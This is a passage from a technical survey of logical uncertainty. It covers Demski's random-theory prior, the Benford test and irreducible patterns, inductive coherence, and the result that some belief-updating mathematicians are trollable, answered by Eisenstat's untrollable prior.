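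Such a language still includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, as well as Fermat's last theorem and Con(PA). All three are Π1 sentences, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one. But the language leaves out the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture in its usual form, and statements that a program halts on every input. Mercier and colleagues, who want a language rich enough for science, reject restrictions of this kind. The predictor can also be wildly overconfident until it finds a counterexample.

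### Weakening coherence further

Sawin and Demski's theorem already assumes very little coherence, so anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion by weakening coherence must drop the third assumption. For example, a predictor could give every Π2 sentence probability 1/2 until it finds a proof or refutation in PA. It would never disbelieve a true Π2 sentence, and it could still come to believe every true Π1 sentence.

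Suppose a program runs forever on input 7, but PA cannot prove that it does. The predictor's probability for "it never halts on input 7" tends to 1, while its probability for "it halts on every input" stays at 1/2. If we read probabilities as prices, a reasoner who uses this predictor will eventually pay nearly $1.50 for two tickets, one on each sentence, that together can pay out at most $1. Good's relaxed rules from 1950 allow conflicts that nobody has noticed, but they do not allow this one, which is visible from the two sentences alone.

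### Leaving some Π1 truths in doubt

Demski kept computability and coherence in the limit, which his 2012 prior already had, and concluded that Gaifman's condition was "probably a bad idea". Garrabrant and colleagues made the same choice with logical inductors, which satisfy the first twelve desiderata and so cannot satisfy the thirteenth, Gaifman's condition. The limit-computable assignments of Mercier and colleagues cannot satisfy it either, since they are coherent over PA.

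As a result, some true Π1 sentences never become certain, and by the argument about the hundred numbers, a few of them stay close to 0. We can prevent this for any particular one. For example, if we assume Con(PA), we can add it to the axioms and require coherence over the stronger theory, which gives it probability 1. We can do the same with any list of true Π1 sentences that a program can print, even an infinite one. But no such list contains every true Π1 sentence, so some always remain in doubt.

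This partly meets a demand Hutter made in his reply, that approximations preserve the condition at least for "hypotheses of practical interest". But the predictor is certain of the added sentences because someone made them axioms, not because it checked more instances. Every added sentence must also be true, because PA refutes any false Π1 sentence, so a single false one makes the enlarged theory inconsistent.

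## Predictors that sample theories or match frequencies

The prior in Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) is coherent and limit-computable, and it leaves Con(PA) in doubt. It grew out of Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, which feeds random bits to a universal computer and measures how often each string comes out. One could apply that method to logic by numbering the sentences and letting the nth bit of a string record whether the nth sentence is true. But Demski points out that the method doesn't take into account that the bits stand for sentences, so it would give some probability to strings that mark a sentence true and its consequences false. Demski therefore built the logic into the random process.

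### Drawing a theory at random

Start with some axioms, such as those of PA, and repeat two steps forever:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a grammar that makes short sentences likelier than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.

P(φ) is the probability that the procedure eventually keeps φ.

With probability 1, a run decides every sentence. Each draw has the same positive chance of producing φ, so φ eventually comes up. If φ is consistent with the theory at that point, the procedure keeps it. Otherwise the theory already refutes φ, and the procedure keeps not-φ when that comes up. Such a run builds a complete consistent theory, so P is coherent by Gaifman's representation theorem.

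As a small example, let A be Con(PA) and B be Con(PA + Con(PA)). PA proves that B implies A. Suppose the grammar produces only four sentences: A and not-A with probability 0.3 each, and the longer B and not-B with probability 0.2 each.

| First sentence drawn | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | B and not-B are equally likely |
| not-A | 0.3 | B is now inconsistent, so not-B follows |
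| B | 0.2 | not-A is now inconsistent, so A follows |
| not-B | 0.2 | A and not-A are equally likely |

Adding the probabilities of the runs that end with A gives P(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and similarly P(B) = 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. The grammar produces A and not-A equally often, but A is more probable because drawing B also brings in A.

As with Feferman's way of completing PA, no program can carry out the consistency check exactly. Demski's approximation makes many runs and gives the tth run only t units of time to look for a contradiction after each draw. A run stops once it has kept φ or not-φ, and the estimate of P(φ) is the share of runs that kept φ. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so runs with an undetected contradiction become rare as t grows, and the estimates converge to P(φ). In the example, early runs have no time to find the proof that B implies A. They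 treat the two sentences as unrelated, and the estimates start near 0.5 for both before moving to 0.6 and 0.35. (Demski's printed code stops a run as soon as it draws φ, even if the check has just rejected it. The theorem requires a run to stop only when it keeps φ.)

The prior is non-dogmatic because P(φ) is at least the chance of drawing φ first. This chance is positive for every sentence consistent with the axioms, including both Con(PA) and its negation.

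The prior violates Gaifman's condition for the same reason, and not only for sentences like Con(PA). We can add a new property Q to the language and write the sentence "Q fails at some number c that codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, and holds at every number below c". This is consistent with PA, although c would have to be nonstandard. It implies Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on, since PA proves of each numeral that it lies below any such c, but it contradicts "for all x, Q(x)". The procedure might draw this sentence first, so the sentence always keeps some probability, however many instances the reasoner sees. Demski acknowledged that belief in a universal claim does not go to 1 as its instances accumulate. He thought this fitted the semantics of first-order logic but seemed undesirable in some cases. Belief in the claim still tends to rise with the instances, even when the claim has a proof that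 is too long for the approximation to find.

### Drawing programs

Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant later changed what the procedure draws, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe in *Inductive Coherence*. In the new version, each draw is an infinite string of coin flips, which a universal computer reads as a program followed by its data. The program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The procedure adds the whole list to the theory if it is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise discards all of it.

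One advantage is that a single draw can add infinitely many sentences. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of PA's induction axioms. No consistent sentence of arithmetic implies them all, but a short program can list them.

The other gain concerns sentences whose proofs are long. Suppose that a program T prints only tautologies, but the axioms do not prove this. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* observes that the original procedure might first draw the sentence "not every sentence that T prints is true". This sentence is consistent with the axioms and, once accepted, it rules out the statement that T is reliable. The approximation must then wait for a separate proof of each tautology. The new version may also accept that sentence, but it eventually draws T itself. Since no consistent theory contradicts a tautology, the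 new version then accepts everything T prints without waiting for the proofs.

The new prior is also limit-computable. At stage n, the approximation takes 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each and runs the computer for 2ⁿ steps on each string. It rejects a list if it finds a contradiction with a proof of length at most 2ⁿ. It also rejects a list if it can refute both ways of extending the theory by some further sentence. Its output for φ is the exact probability that φ survives. At n = 5, this already means averaging over 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of strings, so the approximation is useful for proving theorems but not for making predictions.

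### Ninety per cent of a huge range

In December 2013, participants in a MIRI workshop found a problem with Demski's original prior. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* presents it as follows. Suppose all you learn about Q is that it holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. Take an arbitrary number n in this range, such as the last hundred digits of the whole part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. The probability of Q(n) should be 0.9, but Demski's prior makes it about 0.5.

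Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, credits Paul Christiano with noticing this and explains how it happens. The procedure draws Q(n) and not-Q(n) equally often, so which one comes up first is in effect a fair coin toss. The 90% sentence doesn't affect the tosses until one of the two quotas is full. Only 10⁹⁹ of the statements may be false, and fair tosses use up that allowance after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ statements. From then on, every remaining statement has to be true.

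If exactly nine of ten statements are true, the first statement the procedure reaches is true with probability 1/2. If that statement is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, the procedure tosses a coin for the second statement, and so on.

| Order in which the procedure reaches the statement | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.500 |
| 2nd | 0.750 |
| 3rd | 0.875 |
| 4th | 0.938 |
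| 5th | 0.969 |
| 10th | 0.998 |

The ten probabilities must average exactly 0.9. If the order were completely random, each statement would be equally likely to be in any position, so each would get 0.9. But the procedure tends to reach short sentences first. A number such as 7 has a short name, and so does the hundred-digit number above, because "the last hundred digits of ..." describes it in a few symbols. Most numbers in the range have no description much shorter than their hundred digits. The prior therefore treats numbers with short names as likely exceptions to the 90% rule, even though the length of a number's name has nothing to do with Q.

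Proper conditioning does not avoid the problem, because in almost all the runs where the 90% sentence is true, that sentence, or something that implies it, was accepted near the start, before the coin tosses. If we instead toss a fair coin for every statement and throw out all the runs that don't end with 90% true, then by symmetry each statement is true in 90% of the remaining runs, but such runs are too rare to matter. Ten fair coins give exactly nine heads about 1% of the time, whereas for 10¹⁰⁰ coins the chance of exactly 90% heads is less than 1 in 2 to the power 5 × 10⁹⁹. The chance of drawing the 90% sentence at the very start is enormously larger, though still small, perhaps 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

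The figure of 0.5 is only approximate, because a run may also pick up a general law, such as "Q fails exactly at the multiples of 10", that settles many statements at once. Such laws don't bring the probability back to 0.9, because they make Q more likely for some numbers than for others.

Hahn thought the most promising repair discussed at the workshop was to have the reasoner learn a different sentence, namely that if we draw one of the statements at random, favoring short ones, it is true with probability 90%. This would correct for the order in which the procedure reaches the statements. But the language of arithmetic has no symbol for the weights that the procedure uses, so the workshop would have had to extend both the language and the definition of coherence.

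### First digits that nobody can compute

In Christiano's example, someone tells the reasoner the frequency. A harder task is to discover a frequency from examples and apply it to cases that would take too long to compute. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues proposed a test of this ability in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015).

Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1 this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k × log₁₀(3), and as k grows, the part after the decimal point spreads evenly between 0 and 1. The number begins with a 1 exactly when that part is below log₁₀(2). Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1.

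The test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast:

3↑¹k = 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and people will probably never know its first digit. Someone who has to give a quick probability that this digit is 1 can do no better than to treat 3↑³3 as a typical power of 3 and answer 0.301.

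A predictor passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log₁₀(2) as n grows. It must output a single probability for each sentence, in too little time to compute the digit, so the test measures how good its guesses are before the answers are available. Demski's theorem concerns a different limit, in which the sentence stays the same while the computing time grows, and the probability of any claim about a digit tends to 0 or 1.

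A program can pass the test trivially if someone writes 0.301 into it. Passing by learning is harder, and one natural method fails. Much like Solomonoff's, this method has many programs guess at every sentence and weights each by how often it has been right. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, traces the failure to programs whose guess on one sentence depends on their guess on another.

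For example, let D be the claim that some large number in the sequence begins with a 1, and let D′ be the same claim about a smaller number. Suppose the programs have to answer "D if and only if D′" early on, when they can compute neither digit. This sentence should get a probability of 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. By the time the programs reach D, they may have found that D′ is false, so D is true exactly when the earlier sentence is false. A program that answers D with the opposite of its earlier guess gets both sentences right or both wrong. It needs only one correct guess to get both right, while a program that guesses separately needs two, so it earns more trust. But it gives D a probability of about 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 instead of 0.301.

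### Patterns with nothing left to find

The answer 0.301 is right only if no quick method does better. For example, if the first digit were 1 for every third n and no other, a predictor should use that pattern instead of always answering 0.301. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a sequence of sentences that no quick program can distinguish from the tosses of a biased coin. They work over ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

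Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each of which ZFC proves or refutes, such that a program can recognise the members of S within a time limit. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that the following holds for every program W. Let W pick out some members of S within the time limit, and let r be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that it picks, where m is at least 3. Then

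|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits.

The claims "1 is even", "2 is even" and so on are not an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2, because a short program can pick out exactly the true ones.

The right-hand side comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses strays from its long-run value. In a truly random sequence, the gap between r and p repeatedly reaches roughly a constant times √(log log m)/√m, so a bound that shrank any faster would exclude random sequences. When c × K(W) is 1, the bound is 0.12 after a hundred sentences and 0.0016 after a million.

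The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick out an unusual run of tosses by luck. The number of programs at most doubles with each extra bit, but if c is large enough, the chance that a random sequence breaks the bound for a given program shrinks faster than the number of programs grows. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that if coin tosses decided which sentences were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

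A predictor passes the generalised Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern with probability p, the probabilities it assigns to the sentences in the pattern tend to p. Nobody has proved that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern, or even that these numbers obey Benford's law. Garrabrant and colleagues conjecture both, but note that the conjecture matters little because another fast-growing sequence could replace this one.

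### Searching for a reference class

The algorithm predicts whether a sentence is true by finding a class of similar sentences and using the fraction of them that are true. A forecaster does the same when judging a horse by its record on wet ground. The usual difficulty is that every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The algorithm gives priority to classes that a short program can describe and that contain no simple subclass with a different frequency.

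Suppose the task is to give a probability to sentence number N in a list of all sentences. The algorithm considers the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It uses two programs, each less than log N bits long and each accepting N as a member. X describes a reference class, and Y describes a subsequence that might expose a bad candidate. For each pair, the algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that both programs accept and looks for proofs and refutations in ZFC, stopping at the first sentence that it cannot settle in time. Let Q now be the number of sentences settled, and F the fraction of them that are provable. The pair gives candidate P the score

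B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ).

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises complicated reference classes. The second is the distance between the observed frequency and P, divided by the deviation that the irreducible-pattern bound allows for a program as long as Y.

For each candidate P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores over all Y as P's score, and outputs the P with the lowest score. A candidate P does well only if, for every Y, there is some simple class X whose overlap with Y has a frequency close to P.

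The proof that this works uses the program Z that recognises the irreducible pattern S, first as X and then as Y.

For any sentence in S, the candidate closest to p from below has a score below some number C that does not depend on N. Whatever Y is, we can choose Z as the reference class, so the first term of the score is K(Z), which is constant. The overlap of Z and Y is a part of S that a program picks out, so its frequency is close to p by the definition of an irreducible pattern, and the second term also stays below a constant.

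Take a candidate that differs from p by at least ε, and let Y be Z. Only a reference class shorter than C bits could bring its score below C, and there are finitely many of those. The overlap of each with Z is also a part of S, so its frequency approaches p and stays nearly ε away from the candidate. Because this gap does not shrink and √Q grows faster than √(log log Q), the second term eventually exceeds C for all of these classes. Once N is large enough, every candidate that far from p scores worse than the one near p. Since this holds for every ε, the output tends to p.

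If T(N) is the time limit for the programs, the algorithm runs in time proportional to at most

T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N).

The factor N⁴ comes from four nested loops of up to N iterations each, over the candidates, the programs Y, the programs X and the earlier sentences. The rest is the time needed to simulate a program for T(N) steps.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee about early predictions. If Z is 50 bits long and fills both roles, the candidate 0.301 scores 50. The candidate 0.5 is off by about 0.2, and its score passes 50 only after the algorithm has settled more than 470 million sentences in the class. But for the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, a real computer can provide only two first digits to learn from, 2 and 7.

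In the published version, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) name a different main drawback, which is that the algorithm is not designed to be coherent in the limit. It does have a weaker property. Repeatedly adding two negations to the front of a sentence ψ gives a sequence of sentences equivalent to ψ. If ZFC proves ψ, these sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's probabilities along the sequence tend to 1. If ZFC refutes ψ, they tend to 0. If ZFC does neither, as with its own consistency sentence (assuming that ZFC is consistent), the probabilities may never converge. The Benford test covers only sentences that ZFC proves or refutes, so passing it implies nothing about Gaifman's condition for independent sentences.

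### When the answers arrive late

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied frequencies in a setting closer to machine learning. A predictor has to learn which forecasters in a list to trust, but the answers to its questions arrive after longer and longer delays, as happens when the questions concern ever larger computations.

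Total error is a poor way to compare predictors here. Suppose a predictor must guess the first toss of a fair coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and sees each result only after making all its guesses about that toss. The best forecast is always 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 per guess. A predictor that always forecasts heads with certainty has a higher expected error. But the latest toss accounts for nine tenths of all guesses so far, so whenever it lands heads, this second predictor's average error drops to 0.1 or less, below that of the best forecast. Whenever the coin lands tails, the second predictor falls behind again, so the lead keeps changing indefinitely.

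The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse set of questions, each of which they answered after seeing the result of the one before. This way, a gambler gets credit for each lucky toss only once. If some forecaster on the list gives the best possible probabilities for a subsequence of questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence become as good as that forecaster's. The theorem assumes that the outcomes really are random, which avoids the question of what probability is correct for a digit of π. If no forecaster on the list is optimal, EvOp is not guaranteed to match the best one, and the bounds on how long it takes to learn are very weak.

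### Inductive coherence

A predictor's probabilities can also reflect logical relations between sentences before it can prove the sentences themselves, such as the fact that "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" exclude each other. Coherence in the limit does not require this.

In August 2015 an early post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series proposed a stronger requirement under the name "uniform coherence", and a later post in the series revised the definition. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares gave it its present name and form. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if some program prints it in order and reaches the nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. A predictor M is inductively coherent over PA if it meets three conditions:

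1. Mₙ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence in it implies the next.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

In each sum, n indexes both the predictor's computation time and the sentence. The predictor therefore has to get the nth case roughly right by stage n, even if the shortest proof about that case is far too long to find by then. This rules out predictors that give each sentence arbitrary values for a very long time and reasonable ones afterwards.

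Most of the definition's consequences follow from the third condition. If φₙ is a quickly computable sequence of theorems, we can take ψₙ and χₙ both to be the contradiction 0 = 1. Exactly one of the three is true, and the probability of 0 = 1 tends to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. Similar choices show that the probabilities of provably equivalent sentences approach each other, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences in a sequence tend to 0. A sequence that repeats a single sentence forever is also quickly computable, so the definition implies coherence in the limit. Every inductively coherent predictor therefore leaves some true Π1 sentences in doubt, by the oracle argument about coherent predictors.

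It was at first unknown whether any predictor met the definition. *The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* showed that one does, with a proof due mainly to Fallenstein that depends on drawing programs instead of sentences. For any quickly computable sequence of theorems, there is a program that prints it. At stage n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ random strings, so for large n it almost certainly draws this program. Because the program prints only theorems, its list can contradict only a theory that is already inconsistent, and the consistency check removes such theories given enough time. The approximation therefore accepts φₙ because the program prints it, long before it could find a proof. For the third condition, we apply the same reasoning to the theorems "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true".

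An inductively coherent predictor can still make unreasonable guesses where logic does not determine the probabilities. For example, its probabilities that the 10ⁿth digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 must add up to nearly 1 at stage n, but the definition allows it to give 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent predictor to settle on 1/10. The evidence about their own example was inconclusive. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* withdrew an earlier argument that the program-drawing prior handles frequencies badly, but this does not show that it handles them well.

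The Benford algorithm has the opposite weakness. It may give two mutually exclusive claims high probability if they belong to no irreducible pattern, although it would learn to give each digit probability 1/10 if the digits form irreducible patterns.

The post that proposed uniform coherence already included the question of whether one predictor could have that property and also pass the generalised Benford test. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that researchers could achieve each kind of learning separately but not together, and that the methods for one did not seem to help with the other. Later that year, Garrabrant and colleagues achieved both with logical induction.

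## Updating on proofs one at a time

A coherent reasoner cannot learn a theorem by conditioning on it, because it gave the theorem probability 1 from the start. But a reasoner could begin with a prior that satisfies fewer rules and gives unproved theorems probability below 1, and then condition on each theorem when it is proved. Philosophers have proposed versions of this since the 1960s.

### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

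In 1967, Hacking proposed changing which worlds count as possible in the Dutch book argument, a standard argument for the rules of probability. According to that argument, probabilities are irrational if they commit someone to bets that together lose money in every possible world. A student who doubts a complicated tautology fails this test, since a bet against it loses in every logically possible world. Hacking instead counted every world the student has not yet ruled out, and these include worlds where the tautology is false until the student finishes the truth table. To be coherent, a reasoner's probabilities then need to fit only what it has already worked out.

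Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, extended this to learning. Suppose a reasoner has probabilities for three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false are possible as far as the reasoner knows, so any probabilities are acceptable, even a lower one for C than for A. Once the reasoner notices C's form, this rules out four of the combinations, and P(C) must be at least as large as P(A) and P(B) and no larger than their sum.

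To avoid a sure loss over time, the reasoner must derive the new probabilities from weights on the eight combinations that reproduce the old probabilities. The reasoner deletes the four impossible combinations and rescales the others. But many different weights reproduce the same old probabilities. Suppose P(A) = 1/4, P(B) = 2/3 and P(C) = 3/4. If the weights treat the three sentences as independent, the discovery raises the probabilities to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The rule also permits weights that were already entirely on the four surviving combinations, in which case the probabilities don't change.

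Pettigrew answers Savage's complaint that a person must compute a remote digit of π before betting on it. The reasoner should do the work only if it expects the gain to exceed the cost. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the digit is odd. Buying it without computing the digit has an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who computes the digit first buys the ticket only if it wins, for an expected profit of 30 cents, so the computation is worth up to 20 cents. If reasoning were free, the reasoner would have to know all of logic.

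### Entailment as something to discover

In 1983, Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* made a different proposal, prompted by a puzzle about scientific evidence. Einstein found in 1915 that his equations for gravity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, and this counted in their favour. But astronomers had known about the drift for over half a century, and conditioning on a fact that already has probability 1 leaves all probabilities unchanged.

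Garber's solution was that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that the theory H implies the evidence E. He added the sentence "H implies E" to the language as a single unanalysed unit. The rules of probability cannot see inside it, so they allow it any probability. Garber required only that someone who accepts both H and "H implies E" also accept E:

P(H and E and "H implies E") = P(H and "H implies E").

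In his example, E has probability 1, while H and "H implies E" each have probability 0.4 and are both true with probability 0.3. Learning that H implies E therefore raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber preferred this to a rival model in which the reasoner, on finding a logical relation, just adjusts its beliefs until they are coherent again. He complained that the rival model does not determine whether belief in H should go up or down. Conditioning does, but only because the prior already fixes the direction. The figure of 0.3 could have been anything from 0 to 0.4 without breaking Garber's rules, so the same discovery could have given H any probability from 0 to 1.

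In 2004 Gaifman instead assigned probabilities over limited sets of sentences, so that a reasoner has to respect only the logical relations within the set it is working with. Someone multiplying two large numbers can be coherent over the few dozen sentences in the calculation and ignore the rest of arithmetic. But a larger set may contain a proof that connects two of the original sentences, and coherence over the smaller set gives no guidance about what their probabilities should have been before the reasoner considered the larger one.

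Like Good's amendment, all these proposals leave open the probability of an uncomputed digit. One might still hope that the choice of prior matters less as more proofs come in.

### How to troll a mathematician

Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that this hope fails for a large class of priors. Someone who chooses which true theorems to prove next can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence as far up or down as they like, without ever asserting anything false. He called such reasoners trollable. The simplest version of the result is mainly Garrabrant's, and it assumes three things about the prior P:

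1. P is computable.
2. P is propositionally coherent. It obeys the rules of probability for "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but treats a sentence that starts with "for all" or "there is" as an unanalysed unit.
3. P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

A program can meet the second requirement, unlike full coherence, because a truth table shows whether a combination of sentences is a tautology.

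Let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll first looks for a theorem t that would surprise someone who believed x, meaning that P(t given x) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing their probabilities given x, but Gödel's self-referential sentence rules out such a program. (This assumes a program can compute P's values exactly, as fractions. If it can only approximate them, a threshold slightly above 1/2 works.) To find t, the troll lists the theorems of PA and computes the probability of each given x until it finds one that is low enough.

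The troll then proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. The reasoner deletes the possibility that x is true and t is false, and keeps every possibility in which x is false. The new odds on x are

P(x and t) / P(not-x) = P(t given x) × P(x) / P(not-x),

so they are at most half the old odds. The updated prior still meets all three assumptions, so the troll can find another surprising theorem and do it again. To push x up, the troll plays the same trick on not-x.

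As an example of one round, let x be the Collatz conjecture, to which the reasoner gives probability 0.5, and let t be the true claim that a particular remote digit of π is a 7. The reasoner has not computed the digit, so it gives t probability 0.1, independently of x. The troll computes the digit and announces a proof of "if the Collatz conjecture is true, then this digit is a 7".

| Collatz conjecture | Digit is a 7 | Before | After "x implies t" | After t as well |
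|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| false | false | 0.45 | 0.818 | 0 |

Belief in the conjecture falls from 0.5 to 0.091, although the digit is unrelated to the conjecture. A second digit lowers it to about 0.01. The troll can then switch to theorems that begin "if the Collatz conjecture is false", each of which multiplies the odds of the conjecture by ten.

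The last column shows that the troll does the damage by withholding t. If it also announces t, the belief returns to 0.5. A commenter asked whether the probability would stay within bounds if the prover always followed "x implies t" with "not-x implies t". In this example it would, because the two statements together are equivalent to t. The discussion did not settle the commenter's broader question of which conditions on the prover would be enough in general.

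If P also gives a positive probability to every sentence that is not a propositional contradiction, then the probability of a sentence that PA leaves undecided never reaches 0 or 1. The troll can swing that probability back and forth forever, so the reasoner's beliefs never converge. The probability of a sentence that PA proves or refutes will converge once the proof or refutation arrives, but until then the troll can make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about the sentence.

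Each of the reasoner's steps is hard to fault. Demski gives a real-life example of a similar update, the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and learning of this consequence may reasonably make someone trust the axiom less. Demski worried most that mathematicians who choose their own next theorem might troll themselves.

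Demski's reasoner conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t. He wanted it to respond to a new proof in a way it would have endorsed beforehand. This changes which sentences the troll can manipulate but does not stop the manipulation. Given any sequence of proofs, the troll can insert extra ones so that the probability of some sentence keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If a person shows you red balls from a ball pit, what you should conclude about the pit depends on whether they are picking at random. A reasoner who expected the troll to produce evidence against x would not update on that evidence. Demski liked the idea but did not know how to model it.

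### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source into account, and Demski presented it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Like Demski's 2012 prior, it builds a sequence of sentences by drawing them at random from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. But it discards a sentence only if that sentence propositionally contradicts the ones already kept, and a program can check this. P(φ) is again the probability that the process eventually keeps φ.

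Eisenstat's new idea was to read the sequence as a list of theorems in the order their proofs will arrive. When the nth proof to arrive is a proof of t, the reasoner conditions on the event that t is the nth sentence in the sequence, which is more specific than the event that t is true.

Suppose the announcements so far do not settle φ. Discarding other sentences can only make φ likelier to be drawn next, so the next draw is φ with a chance of at least μ(φ), and P(φ) is at least μ(φ). Likewise, the next draw is not-φ with a chance of at least μ(not-φ), so P(φ) is at most 1 − μ(not-φ). These bounds hold at every stage, whatever the troll has proved.

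To see how the trick loses force, suppose that x, not-x, t and not-t have a chance of almost 1/4 each, and that all other sentences are very unlikely. At first, x has probability 1/2. A reasoner who conditions on the truth of "x implies t" deletes one of four equally likely combinations, and x drops to 1/3. Under Eisenstat's rule, the reasoner instead asks what the process will draw after that announcement:

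| Next sentence drawn | Chance | Resulting probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1/4 | 1 |
| not-x | 1/4 | 0 |
| t | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| not-t | 1/4 | 0 |

The average is 3/8, so x falls less. Further implications can lower it again, but never below μ(x), which is nearly 1/4 here.

The floor is high only because the example has so few sentences. If μ halves with every extra symbol, a sentence of a hundred symbols may have a floor near 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A troll could still push that sentence's probability very close to zero, so convergence is a more useful property than the floor.

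Let ψ be a sentence that the announcements never settle, and let ε be a small tolerance. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so there is a finite set of sentences, including ψ, such that the sentences outside it have a total probability below μ(ψ) × ε/2. If we keep drawing from μ, ψ comes up before any outside sentence with probability more than 1 − ε/2. (This calculation comes from a commenter who found the original argument hard to follow.) When this happens, the process either keeps ψ or has already refuted it using other sentences in the set, so the set settles ψ by itself with probability more than 1 − ε/2.

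If the set has twenty members, there are 2²⁰ ways for them to be true or false. Each announcement can permanently rule out some of these combinations, so after finitely many announcements the list of remaining combinations stops changing. From then on, the probabilities with which draws within the set settle ψ stay fixed, and P(ψ) can never again move by more than ε. The same reasoning shows that the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If every theorem of PA is eventually announced, the limit is coherent over PA.

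A program can compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time, and it can also list the theorems of PA. Combining the two gives a logical predictor with a coherent limit, and such a predictor cannot satisfy Gaifman inductivity. We can see the failure directly, because the reasoner's probability for Con(PA) never rises above 1 − μ(not-Con(PA)), however many theorems it hears.

### Learning which programs to trust

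An untrollable reasoner of this kind learns patterns poorly. An announcement affects later draws only by ruling out propositional contradictions, so a million announced instances of "for all x, Q(x)" do not directly support either the universal claim or the next instance. The reasoner does not recognize that not-Q(5) contradicts the universal claim until a theorem connecting the two is announced. It also cannot learn from experience that a certain program prints only true sentences.

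*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes to fix this by adding a pool of constraints. Each constraint is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. The process that generates the sequence repeats three steps:

1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it keeps to its time limit and accepts the sentences so far.
2. Draw a sentence s, and run every program in the pool on the list extended by s and on the list extended by not-s. Remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
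3. Add s or not-s to the list at random. The odds are the total weight of the programs that accept only s against the total weight of those that accept only not-s. Then remove the losing side.

One possible constraint is a program that rejects any list containing both "machine M prints s" and "not-s". If M is reliable, the announcements gradually rule out this program's competitors but never the program itself, so the reasoner comes to trust M about sentences whose proofs are far too long to check. Propositional consistency is the same kind of constraint, and it is the only one in Eisenstat's prior.

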